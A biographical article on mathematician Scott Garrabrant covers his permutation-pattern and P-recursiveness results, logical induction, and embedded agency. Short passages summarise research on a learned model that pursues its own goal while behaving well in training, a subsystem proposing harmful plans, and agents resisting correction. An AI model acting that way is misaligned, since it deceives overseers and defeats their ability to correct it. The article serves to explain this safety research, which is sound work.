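# Scott Garrabrant: from combinatorics at UCLA to agent foundations at MIRI

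## Doctoral work at UCLA: counts that follow no simple recurrence, 2011–2015

Scott Garrabrant is an American mathematician who received his doctorate in 2015 from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite objects. From December 2015 until the end of June 2024 he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the risk that advanced artificial intelligence destroys or disempowers humanity. He worked there on agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research into what agents are and how they reason, decide and trust. This research is meant to make AI alignment a well-posed problem.

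### Training

Garrabrant earned a BA in mathematics (with honors) and computer science at Pitzer College in 2011, according to the vita in his dissertation, *P-Recursive Integer Sequences and Automata Theory* (2015). At UCLA, he held a Eugene Cota-Robles Fellowship from 2011 to 2015, the Chancellor's Prize for the first two of those years and a Dissertation Year Fellowship in 2015. The combinatorialist Igor Pak advised him and chaired his committee, which also included Rafail Ostrovsky, Bruce Rothschild and Alexander Sherstov. All three chapters of the dissertation are based on papers that Garrabrant wrote with Pak. While still a student, he also began working on logical uncertainty, the problem that led him to MIRI.

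### P-recursive sequences and forbidden patterns

When a combinatorialist cannot find a formula for a count, the next best thing is often a rule that gives each term from the few before it. An integer sequence a(0), a(1), a(2), … is polynomially recursive, or P-recursive, if its terms satisfy one fixed linear recurrence

q₀(n)·a(n) + q₁(n)·a(n−1) + … + qₖ(n)·a(n−k) = 0,

where q₀, …, qₖ are polynomials in n with integer coefficients, not all of them zero. The Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, … are a standard example. They satisfy (n+1)C(n) = (4n−2)C(n−1). Put n = 4 and C(3) = 5, and this becomes 5·C(4) = 14·5, so C(4) = 14.

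Such a recurrence makes a sequence easy to compute, since the number of steps to the n-th term grows only polynomially with n. The generating function of a sequence is the power series with the sequence as its coefficients, and a sequence is P-recursive exactly when this series is D-finite, meaning that it satisfies a linear differential equation with polynomial coefficients. Some natural sequences are not P-recursive, including the primes and the number of ways to write n as a sum of positive integers, ignoring order.

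The sequences here count permutations. A permutation of length n is an ordering of the numbers 1 to n. It contains a shorter permutation, called the pattern, if some of its entries, read from left to right with gaps allowed, are in the same relative order as the pattern's entries. Otherwise it avoids the pattern. Of the six permutations of length three, only 123 contains the pattern 123, so the other five avoid it. Among those of length four, 1324 contains it, because 1, 2 and 4 rise from left to right, while 2143 avoids it, because no three of its entries rise. Fourteen of the 24 avoid it. Five and fourteen are the Catalan numbers C(3) and C(4), and for every n, the number of permutations of length n that avoid 123 is C(n). The count for this pattern is therefore P-recursive.

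One can also forbid several patterns at once. Ira Gessel asked in 1990 whether the resulting counts are always P-recursive, and in 1996 John Noonan and Doron Zeilberger conjectured that they are, for every finite set of patterns. Hundreds of papers on particular sets then gave examples that supported the conjecture. But Vatter (2026), in *An Assortment of Problems in Permutation Patterns*, recalls that Richard Stanley leaned towards a negative answer on a special case well before anyone had one, and Zeilberger himself seems to have given up on the conjecture because nobody could count the permutations that avoid the pattern 1324.

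### The disproof

Garrabrant and Pak (2015) refuted the conjecture in *Pattern Avoidance Is Not P-Recursive*, with an argument that depends only on whether the counts are odd or even.

The argument starts from a lemma about parity. If each odd term of a P-recursive integer sequence is replaced by 1 and each even term by 0, the resulting infinite string always omits at least one finite string. The Catalan numbers, which satisfy (n+1)C(n) = (4n−2)C(n−1), illustrate why. When n is even, n+1 is odd and 4n−2 is even, so if C(n−1) is odd, C(n) must be even. For example, 14 follows 5, and 1430 follows 429. The pair 11 can therefore never end at an even position. The string 101101101 cannot occur because it contains 11 twice, three places apart, and one of those pairs would have to end at an even position.

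The general proof does the same for a recurrence of any length k. It considers only values of n, spaced a power of two apart, at which the number of factors of two in each polynomial's value stays constant. When a suitably chosen term is the only odd one among the previous k, the recurrence gives a(n) the same parity at all these positions, so one of two short strings cannot occur there. Some block of length 2k+1 contains both strings. Because that length is odd, repeating the block enough times places each string at positions with every possible remainder modulo that power of two, so the sequence cannot contain the repeated block.

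A count is therefore not P-recursive if its sequence of odd and even values contains every finite pattern. Garrabrant and Pak obtained such a count from a two-stack automaton. This is a finite network of points joined by arrows, together with two stacks, which are lists that change only at the end. Each point carries an instruction to add a particular symbol to one of the stacks, remove a particular symbol from one of them, or do nothing. A path from the start point to the end point is balanced if, whenever a symbol is to be removed, it is at the end of its stack, and both stacks finish empty. Their count, G(n), is the number of balanced paths of length n.

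Their automaton counts in binary. A balanced path begins by putting k markers on each stack, where k can be any positive integer. It then goes round a loop that carries a binary number from one stack to the other and back, raises it by one, and uses up a marker from each stack, until the number k itself stands written on a stack. Last, it removes the digits one by one. It can switch to the exit branch only at a digit 1, and on that branch each removal takes two steps where it took one before, so the total length of the path reveals at which digit it switched. In the version of the automaton from the dissertation's first chapter, the balanced paths have lengths

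j + 6k + 2(⌊log₂ 1⌋ + ⌊log₂ 2⌋ + … + ⌊log₂ k⌋),

one path for each k and each j such that the j-th binary digit of k is 1 (the brackets mean rounding down). No two paths share a length, so the number of paths of a given length is always 0 or 1. It is 1 at length 7, which spells the number one. At lengths 15 and 16 it is 1 and 0, binary for two, and at lengths 23 and 24 it is 1 and 1, binary for three. Every positive integer turns up in its turn. Since every finite string of digits lies inside the binary form of some integer, the path counts omit no string at all.

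What remains is to turn paths into permutations, and this takes up most of the paper. For convenience Garrabrant and Pak worked with partial patterns, which are grids of 0s and 1s with at most one 1 in each row and column. They showed that for any finite set of these, some finite set of ordinary patterns gives exactly the same counts. Write N(F, n) for the number of permutations of length n that avoid everything in the set F. Their Main Lemma states that for every two-stack automaton there are sets F and F′ of partial patterns, and integers c, d ≥ 1, such that

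N(F, cn+d) − N(F′, cn+d) ≡ G(n) (mod 2) for all n.

In words, the difference between the two counts is odd exactly when the number of balanced paths of length n is odd.

The construction treats a permutation as a grid with a single 1 in every row and column, and uses 42 different 10 × 10 permutation grids as an alphabet. Of these, 31 stand for the points of the automaton, six stand for its stack symbols, and five hold the structure together. The argument depends on two of these five, B and B′. The set F′ is F with B and B′ added, so the difference on the left counts the large grids that avoid F but contain at least one B or B′. In some of these grids, a B can be exchanged for a B′, or a B′ for a B, without creating a forbidden pattern. Making the leftmost such exchange gives another grid of the same kind, and doing it again restores the original. These grids therefore come in pairs and contribute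 0 modulo 2.

Only the grids that allow no exchange are left. Garrabrant and Pak chose the patterns in F so that these grids have a rigid layout. Copies of B run along one diagonal, and the blocks for the automaton's points run along another, in the order the path visits them. Other blocks pair the step that adds a symbol to a stack with the step that removes it. If the path adds a symbol at step i and removes it at step j, one block for that symbol is in the row for step i and the column for step j, and another is in the row for step j and the column for step i. Every balanced path corresponds to exactly one such grid, and for this automaton a path of length n gives a grid with 30n + 20 rows.

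If the conjecture were true, the counts for F and F′ would both be P-recursive. Subtracting two P-recursive sequences, or keeping every c-th term of one, gives another P-recursive sequence, so the difference between the counts along the positions cn+d would also be P-recursive. But the odd-even record of that difference contains every finite string, which the parity lemma rules out for P-recursive sequences. At least one of F and F′ is therefore a counterexample, though the argument does not determine which.

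The counterexample is very large, using up to 6,854 partial patterns of size at most 80 × 80. These correspond to fewer than 80! ordinary patterns of length 80, which is below 10¹¹⁹, and Garrabrant and Pak remarked that small technical tricks would reduce this number to a little under 30,000. They made no effort to find a small set, but their construction is general. It encodes two-stack automata, which can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so the limits of computation also apply to counting permutations. Garrabrant and Pak deduced that no algorithm can decide, given two finite sets of patterns, whether their counts agree in parity at every length. They also showed, under a widely believed assumption of complexity theory, that for some finite set no algorithm computes the counts in time polynomial in n. This is a stronger result than the lack of a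 recurrence, because some sequences that are not P-recursive are still easy to compute, such as the number of ways to write n as a sum of positive integers, ignoring order.

### Linear groups, and why the method was new

The parity lemma and the automaton were first built for a different problem, the subject of the dissertation's first chapter. Given a finite set of invertible matrices with integer entries, one can count the products of n matrices from the set that equal the identity matrix. Maxim Kontsevich had asked whether this count is always P-recursive. *Words in Linear Groups, Random Walks, Automata and P-Recursiveness* (Garrabrant and Pak, 2018), the paper version of the chapter, gives two proofs that it is not.

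One proof translates the automaton into matrices. An arrow from point i to point j becomes a product sᵢ⁻¹·r·sⱼ, where r represents the stack instruction. When these products are multiplied in a chain, the sⱼ at the end of one cancels with the start of the next only if the second arrow begins where the first ended, and the r's cancel only if the stacks finish empty. An extra matrix leads from the end point back to the start. Products equal to the identity then correspond to balanced paths, and the parity lemma completes the proof. All the matrices are 4 × 4, with integer entries and determinant 1.

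The other proof uses the older method of examining growth rates. An integer P-recursive sequence that grows no faster than exponentially must behave, for large n, like a sum of terms of the form A·λⁿ·n^α·(log n)^β. Dividing Kontsevich's count by the total number of products of length n gives the probability that a random walk on the group has returned to its starting point after n steps. For some groups of 3 × 3 matrices, this probability shrinks roughly like ρ to the power of the cube root of n, with ρ below 1. No sum of those terms shrinks this way, so the count for these groups is not P-recursive.

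The second proof draws on deep theorems from analysis, number theory, probability and group theory, while the first needs only elementary steps. More importantly, a proof by growth rates needs a precise estimate of the count, and such estimates are rare for permutation patterns. Bóna (2024), in *Long Increasing Subsequences and Non-algebraicity*, calls them "very hard to establish". The parity method needs no estimate, so it could be applied to the Noonan–Zeilberger conjecture. In the abstract of his dissertation, Garrabrant describes the two chapters as the first results to disprove P-recursiveness with automata theory; earlier results had mostly relied on asymptotics. The 2016 ACM-SIAM Symposium on Discrete Algorithms, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, accepted a version of the permutation chapter.

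### Irrational tiles

The third chapter has a positive result. *Counting With Irrational Tiles* (Garrabrant and Pak, 2014) counts the ways to fill a strip of height 1 with tiles from a finite set. If all the lengths are rational, the theory is classical and the counts follow a simple recurrence. Irrational lengths give a much richer class of counts. For example, two rectangular tiles might have lengths ½ − α and ½ + α, where α is irrational and between 0 and ½. Filling a strip of whole-number length n then takes n tiles of each kind, in any order, because the irrational parts must cancel. This gives "2n choose n" tilings, which is 2 for length 1, 6 for length 2 and 70 for length 4.

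The main theorem equates the class of sequences that arise in this way with two other classes, both defined without tiles. One consists of certain sums of products of binomial coefficients. The other comes from power series in several variables, built from the variables by addition, multiplication and the operation 1/(1−G), where G has no constant term, without subtracting one series from another. Each sequence consists of the coefficients of the terms in which all the variables have the same exponent n. For the two tiles above, the series is 1/(1−x−y).

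All these sequences are P-recursive, but the converse seems to fail. Garrabrant and Pak conjectured that the Catalan numbers, which are P-recursive, do not belong to the class, even though they come from a series of the same general kind if subtraction is allowed. *Analytic Combinatorics in Several Variables* (2017) discusses both the theorem and the conjecture in its treatment of series with non-negative coefficients.

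### The question for a single pattern

Combinatorialists have mainly cited the disproof as evidence of how irregular these counts can be, and have directed their own proofs at other questions. Miklós Bóna's *Supercritical Sequences, and the Nonrationality of Most Principal Permutation Classes* credits Garrabrant and Pak with the negative answer, then turns to a case it leaves open, permutations that avoid a single pattern. It proves that for most single patterns the generating function is not a quotient of two polynomials. Such quotients are only a small part of what P-recursiveness would allow, which suggests how hard the single-pattern case is. In his 2024 paper, Bóna cites the disproof as the only case in which someone had shown that the generating function of such a class satisfies no polynomial equation by proving the stronger fact that it is not D-finite.

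Much smaller counterexamples arrived in 2026. Garrabrant and Pak had named two leading candidates in 2015: the pair 4231 and 4123, and the triple 4123, 4231 and 4312. In *q-Difference Equations for two classes of Pattern Avoiding Permutations*, Zinn-Justin (2026) proves that the counts for the triple and for the pair 4123 and 4312 are not P-recursive. Two patterns of length four are therefore enough, whereas the original construction from automata used thousands of length 80. His proof uses analysis to show that each generating function has infinitely many singularities, while a D-finite function can have only finitely many.

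The question is still open for a single pattern. In a final revision dated 4 November 2026, Vatter notes that the disproof does not settle it, and says that counting the permutations that avoid 1324 is surely the best-known open problem in the field. (He states his problems as they stood in the summer of 2025 and adds later results at the end.) Another paper from the autumn of 2026, *Shuffle automata and the growth of 1324-avoiding permutations*, is still about how fast that count grows.

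Numerical evidence suggests that the number of 1324-avoiding permutations is not P-recursive. In *On the growth rate of 1324-avoiding permutations*, Conway and Guttmann (2014) extended the known values and found that the count appears to grow like 11.6ⁿ multiplied by a factor of the form μ^(n^σ). Garrabrant and Pak pointed out that if σ = ½, as the data suggested, the theorem on growth rates would rule out P-recursiveness. A proof would have to establish that factor or find some other obstruction. Garrabrant and Pak thought their own tools were unlikely to yield a proof, because a single short pattern leaves too little room to encode a machine.

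## Logical uncertainty and the move to MIRI, 2013–2017

While he was still researching how to count permutations at UCLA, Garrabrant began working on how sure one should be of a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted, a question from the philosophy of probability.

### What probability theory leaves out

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that logic has already fixed. A person may know a computer program and its input exactly, and still not know what it will print because they have not had time to work through the calculation. This differs from not knowing the output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see.

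Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, it is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1+1=2. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2, before calculating anything. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives this example and traces the difficulty, usually called the problem of logical omniscience, back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. The problem matters for artificial intelligence because a system that reasons about computer programs, including itself, cannot run every program to see what it does.

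### A meetup and a workshop

By his own account, Garrabrant came to logical uncertainty in 2013 through Less Wrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. He wanted a way to merge different probabilities for the same event, so that an agent could reconcile its beliefs about two facts when they turned out to be logically equivalent. His procedure repeatedly found sets of statements whose probabilities should have summed to one but did not, and adjusted those probabilities to bring the sum closer to one.

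In December 2013 Garrabrant described his proposal to Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at his local Less Wrong meetup. Demski, of the University of Southern California, had published his own method for assigning probabilities to logical sentences the year before, and was almost the only other person working on the problem. Demski thought Garrabrant's proposal was either wrong or equivalent to his own. Garrabrant later wrote that Demski had been right and had the better proposal.

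In April 2014 the two started the first workshop in MIRIx, MIRI's program of locally run research workshops. It met in Los Angeles to work on logical uncertainty. They tried to prove that the procedure converges, but gave up when they noticed that updating on "A implies B" could sharply lower its probability for B. This cannot happen under the ordinary rules of probability, because "A implies B" is true whenever B is. The new probability of B is therefore P(B) divided by P(A implies B), which is never less than P(B).

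That August they visited MIRI and talked with Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. One topic was giving probability 1/10 to the claim that a very late digit of π is 0. Garrabrant soon turned this idea into a project for the Los Angeles group.

### The Benford test

In many collections of numbers, the first digit is 1 far more often than 9. Under Benford's law, the frequency of a leading digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 0.301 for d = 1. The powers of 3 provably follow this law. One of them, 3↑↑↑3, is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and nobody can calculate it. It either begins with a 1 or doesn't, and probably no one will ever know which. A reasoner who has to answer quickly can hardly do better than to give a probability of 0.301 that it does.

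To pass the Benford test, a program must assign probabilities that converge to log₁₀(2), about 0.301, as it is given the same question about ever larger numbers of this type, with limited time for each. A programmer could cheat by writing 0.301 into the code, so the challenge is to find a general method that arrives at the number without having it built in.

One natural candidate was Solomonoff induction, an idealized theory of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simple ones that fit the data. Garrabrant (2015) described a time-limited version in a series of forum posts, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. It slowly works out the true answers to early questions, draws random programs (short ones more often) until one reproduces all of those answers, and uses that program's guess for the current question. Another post in the series describes a weaker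 test, in which the algorithm is allowed to know in advance that only its answers to the first-digit questions will count. The Solomonoff version passes this weaker test but probably fails the full one.

The problem is that it selects programs for getting the whole list right at once. Suppose an early question is whether two huge numbers, X and Y, either both begin with a 1 or both don't. A program has no time to compute either digit, so it has to guess, and the right probability of a "yes" is about 0.58. A much later question is whether Y begins with a 1, and by then there has been time to find out that X does. A program can now keep a perfect record only if its answer about Y matches its old guess about the pair, so the frequency of "yes" answers about Y drifts away from 0.301. Programs that change their guesses about pairs to get Y right give the wrong frequency for the pairs. Garrabrant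 had an argument for this failure on a restricted set of questions, but no full proof. He believed the failure would extend to any method that scores programs by their number of correct answers and samples them by score and simplicity.

In March 2015, after about six months of failed attempts, he found an algorithm that passes. It drops the single running score and looks for a reference class. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, first define when a series of statements is as good as random. Each statement must be provable or refutable, and a quick program must be able to recognize the members of the series. Then take any other quick program W that picks out some of the members, and let r be the fraction of true statements among the first m that it picks. The series is an irreducible pattern with probability p if, for some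 constant c and every such W,

|r − p| < c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m,

where K(W) is the length of W in bits. The bound on the right is about as far as the results of a weighted coin would stray, so no quick rule can find a part of the series that is noticeably truer than the rest.

To answer question N, the algorithm tries the probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. For each candidate, it searches for a short program that picks out a class of statements including the one in question, and for further programs that pick out a part of that class where the known frequency of true statements differs from the candidate. It scores the length of the first program against the size of the discrepancy, and chooses the candidate with the best worst-case score. Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that the algorithm's answers converge to p on every irreducible pattern with probability p. It remains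 a plausible conjecture that the first digits of these towers form such a pattern, with probability log₁₀(2).

MIRI's *New paper* lists the preprint's six authors as Garrabrant, Siddharth Bhaskar, Demski, Joanna Garrabrant, George Koleszarik and Evan Lloyd. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen joined them for the version in the proceedings of a July 2016 conference on artificial general intelligence. They acknowledged that the running time made their algorithm impractical. Unlike Demski's method, it was not designed to satisfy the laws of probability in the long run. Garrabrant now had one algorithm that handled patternless statements and another that eventually produced consistent beliefs, and he set out to find a single algorithm that did both.

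### Recruitment, and two steps on the way

Garrabrant had meant to ask MIRI for a summer job so that he could write up the Benford result, but he became a contractor instead. He attended his first MIRI workshop in May 2015 and joined its first summer fellows program in July. In its September newsletter, MIRI (2015) announced that a successful fundraiser and summer workshop series would allow it to hire him and Mihály Bárász as full-time researchers later that year. In December, MIRI (2015) reported that Garrabrant was joining the full-time team that month.

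Two papers from April 2016 record his progress. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) starts from the observation that consistency in the limit is a weak requirement, because an algorithm can meet it while giving a theorem any probability it likes until it finds a proof, then switching to 1. Inductive coherence is a stronger requirement. If a fast program prints triples of statements, with exactly one statement in each triple provably true, then the probabilities that the algorithm gives to the n-th triple in its n-th round must approach a sum of 1, even if the proofs are extremely long. This implies that if a fast program prints only theorems, the algorithm's probabilities for them also approach 1. Garrabrant had defined the property at the summer program, and a few months later Fallenstein showed that a modified form of Demski's method has it. However, the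 definition covers only relations that logic can prove, so it gives no guidance on a statement that is true 30% of the time.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied a learner that must predict large computations long before it sees the results. They showed that with such delays, the usual method of comparing forecasters by total score can mislead. Suppose one coin toss decides a single outcome, the next decides ten, the next a hundred, and so on, and forecasters must predict every outcome of a toss before they see any of them. The best forecast is always 0.5. But a forecaster who always predicts heads pulls well ahead in total score each time a toss comes up heads, because the latest toss decides more outcomes than all the earlier ones together. Their algorithm, EvOp, therefore compares two forecasters only on predictions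 spaced so that the result of each is known before the next is made. If one of its forecasters is optimal, EvOp eventually predicts as well, but the bounds on how long this takes are, in their words, "very, very weak".

### Logical induction

In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant saw that his two goals, passing the Benford test and being consistent in the long run, were cases of a single one. He needed an algorithm whose probabilities no gambler could beat, even one who sees them each day and may bet against them at any time, starting with finite wealth. If the probabilities fail the Benford test, one type of gambler can win without limit, and if they are inconsistent in the long run, another type can. Jessica Taylor pointed out that the gamblers' strategies should be continuous, and the same day they showed that unbeatable probabilities exist. The next six months went mostly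 into cleaning up the theory, and the paper appeared that September.

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75%. A separate process, such as a program that searches for proofs, adds to a list of theorems day by day. Each trader is a program that, on day n, can run for a time polynomial in n and then places orders to buy and sell at that day's prices.

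A trader's holdings on a given day have a possible value for each way of assigning true or false to statements that is consistent, by propositional logic alone, with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above, so that its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market, and a sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor. The older "Dutch book" arguments for probability theory forbid any set of bets that is sure to lose. This standard is too strict for a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker who knows one more theorem can always offer such bets.

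A trader can profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose it buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. If "A or B" is then proved, the shares are worth at least $10 together, even if neither A nor B is ever proved.

If 30% of the statements in a patternless series are true and the market keeps pricing each new one at 0.5, a trader can sell one share, wait until a proof or refutation settles it, and then sell the next. Each sale brings in 50 cents and costs a dollar 30% of the time, so the trader gains an average of 20 cents a share. Since it never has more than one share unsettled, and the frequency of true statements settles at 30%, its losses are bounded while its gains grow without limit. The criterion rules this out, so the price can't stay at 0.5. The same strategy exploits any price that stays above 0.3, and a buyer can exploit any price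 that stays below it.

This is the idea behind the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies, which covers the Benford test. In the theorem, "patternless" means that 30% of the statements are true in every part of the series that a polynomial-time rule can single out, even if the rule also uses the prices. Otherwise, the statements that come up just when the trader is free to sell might be true more often than the rest.

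Two other theorems cover the rest of what Garrabrant wanted. The first shows that the price of every statement converges, since a trader could otherwise buy low and sell high forever. The final prices form a consistent probability distribution, with 1 for theorems, 0 for statements that the theory refutes, and sums that add up correctly for statements that exclude each other. The second, provability induction, concerns any sequence of theorems that a fast program can print. The price of the n-th theorem on day n approaches 1, however long its proof. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. From some day on, the market gives a probability near 1 to the claim that the n-th output is one of the three, perhaps long before anyone could run the program that far. However, this lead is measured in market days, and the algorithm may need an enormous amount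 of computation for each one.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that logical inductors exist, by constructing one. Their algorithm gives each trader a budget and a small weight and combines the traders into one supertrader, adding more traders every day. If any single trader could exploit the market, so could the supertrader. The algorithm then finds and posts prices at which the supertrader makes almost no profit, whatever turns out to be true.

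Traders' strategies must be continuous so that some price balances their orders. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at any price under 50 cents and sell at any price from 50 cents up, no price would balance their orders. A continuous strategy cannot jump from buying to selling, so at some price in between it does neither. The same condition lets a logical inductor hold accurate beliefs about its own probabilities while avoiding the paradoxes of self-reference.

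The paper lists 17 properties that people have wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. The algorithm has the first 12, and 10 of those follow from the criterion. One of the other five, certainty about a general law after enough confirming examples, is incompatible with properties the algorithm has.

Nearly all the guarantees hold only in the long run, and nobody can calculate in advance how long that is. Suppose a formula gave, for every level short of 100%, the day by which each theorem's price must have passed that level. Anyone could then decide whether a statement is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the price misses a deadline. No algorithm can decide this for every statement, so no such formula exists. "Logical Induction" calls the algorithm's running time "abysmal" and says it is not for practical use. The paper compares the algorithm to Solomonoff's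 theory, which no computer can carry out but which set a pattern for practical methods that combine the advice of many predictors.

### The co-authors

Taylor's part is the best documented of the four. Besides the point about continuity, she had proved a lemma that Garrabrant used in January 2016 for a stronger version of the Benford test. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, also co-authored both April papers. Benson-Tilsen, who was affiliated with both MIRI and the University of California, Berkeley, later defended the result in discussion with mathematicians. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and former trader at Jane Street, had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. He became a MIRI research fellow in September 2015 and presented the result at a conference in San Francisco in 2016.

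The same five published a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017). By then the group was dispersing. The April 2017 entry in MIRI's *Research Workshops* still lists Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen at MIRI, and now Demski too, but it lists Critch at Berkeley and Taylor as independent.

### Reception

MIRI (2016) took questions from the public on an online forum in October 2016. Soares recalled that a year earlier he had named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. They were:

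- reasoning well, in the long run, under logical uncertainty;
- finding the best available decision, given a model of the world and a set of goals;
- learning about an environment from inside it;
- working out what goals refer to in a realistic model of the world;
- reasoning about the behavior of smarter reasoners.

Soares said that logical induction was serious progress on "two (maybe three)" of them. He did not say which, though the first is an obvious match. He had co-written the paper he was judging, and he later lost confidence in this kind of research.

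Outside opinion was divided. In the same session, Rob Bensinger of MIRI reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered the paper important and theoretically interesting. He also said that research advisors to Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, did not think logical uncertainty was likely to matter for safety, and that its reviewers were unimpressed by a set of preliminary results leading to logical induction. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) came out of that assessment. The reviewers' verdict on the preliminary results is little evidence about the final theorem, but the doubt about relevance applies equally to both. Peter (2016) called logical induction a "potentially important result" in *Logical Induction*, a post on his investing blog, and used the name Garrabrant induction.

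The most substantial criticism came from David Corfield, a philosopher who had written on degrees of belief in mathematics. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, had explained the paper enthusiastically on a group blog read by mathematicians, and hoped that it would shed light on informal probabilistic arguments for conjectures. Corfield replied in the comments that mathematicians' degrees of belief rest largely on analogy. He noted that, as the paper acknowledges, nobody can direct the algorithm at a particular conjecture and have it look for relevant evidence. He suggested that the source of a mathematician's reasoned belief in a conjecture is one of the most interesting parts of the subject.

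Benson-Tilsen answered that logical inductors do pick up analogies, in a sense. If fast programs can print two series of statements that tend to be true or false together, the prices of each pair will converge, except where some trader has found a way to do better. And if mathematicians make their creative leaps by a polynomial-time procedure, some trader uses that procedure too, so the prices must become at least as accurate as the mathematicians. Mike Shulman, another commenter, doubted that many real analogies come as neatly matched lists. Yuan thought that how people use analogy was probably a matter for cognitive science, whereas the paper is about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power ought to think. Benson-Tilsen's answer is mathematically sound, but it shows only that the prices will eventually reflect a good analogy. It does not explain how anyone finds one, which was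 Corfield's question.

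## Embedded agency, factored sets and later theory, from 2017

A reasoner that is smaller than its world cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows. Logical induction addresses this limitation. From 2017 Garrabrant turned to such a reasoner's other limitations, and then to the underlying ideas of agent, choice and time.

### An agent inside its world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two imaginary agents. The paper is a version of an illustrated series they had posted the year before. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no screen or controller, she is too small to store an accurate model of her world, and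 she can alter herself. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and her parts may work against her.

Standard theories of rational action describe Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant's main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) take up this criticism in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where they try to prove that the failures people commonly ascribe to AIXI do occur, mainly for a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

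Demski and Garrabrant divide Emmy's situation into four overlapping problems:

- **Decision theory:** how to compare actions when one's own choice is just another fact about the world, as when an exact copy of Emmy faces the same decision and she must ask whether she is choosing for both.
- **Embedded world-models:** how to reason with models that fit inside a small mind, for example when an agent discovers that its goal refers to things that the real world does not contain.
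- **Robust delegation:** how to build a more intelligent successor that stays faithful to its maker, for instance one that lets the maker correct it even though the correction interferes with its current goal.
- **Subsystem alignment:** how to keep an agent's parts from pursuing ends of their own, as when an agent that wants to save the world creates a part to make money, and that part proposes plans that would destroy the world for profit.

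The five-and-ten problem, which Fallenstein described in 2013 and Garrabrant wrote about in 2017, shows how badly the first of these can go wrong. An agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

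If the agent found a proof of the statement "if I take the 5, I get $5, and if I take the 10, I get $0", it would take the $5. The statement would then be true, because in logic an "if" whose condition is false counts as true. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem (1955), any statement with that property is provable. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the $5, and thinking for longer does not help.

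Garrabrant worked on two narrower papers in the same period. With David Manheim, he distinguished four ways in which a measure stops being useful once someone optimizes it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a coach picks basketball players by height. The tallest candidates will usually be less skilled than their height suggests, because skill depends only partly on height (regressional). Among the very tallest people, height may no longer predict skill at all, since extreme height often comes with illness (extremal). Thick soles raise a player's measured height without improving their game (causal), and candidates who know the rule may lie about their height (adversarial).

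The other paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), applies subsystem alignment to machine learning. Evan Hubinger led it, and Garrabrant was the last of its five authors. Training is a search for a model that scores well, and the model it finds may itself search for ways to reach some goal. That goal can differ from the one the designers trained for. The model may still behave well in training because doing so serves its own goal.

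### Cartesian frames

"Embedded Agency" names problems without offering a theory of Emmy. Garrabrant's first attempt at one drops the assumption that the world comes already divided into an agent and its surroundings. A Cartesian frame is a table in which the rows are an agent's options, the columns are possible states of the environment, and each cell holds the world that results. Different tables over the same worlds divide them differently. Mathematicians already knew these tables as Chu spaces, and Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, renamed them for this use. His basic example is an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather:

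| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| **No umbrella** | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

An agent can ensure a property of the world if some row has it in every column, and can prevent the property if some row has it in no column. Here the agent can both ensure and prevent having an umbrella, so in Garrabrant's terms it controls whether it has one. It can prevent "no umbrella in rain" by taking an umbrella, but it cannot ensure it, because the sun may shine. It can neither ensure nor prevent rain.

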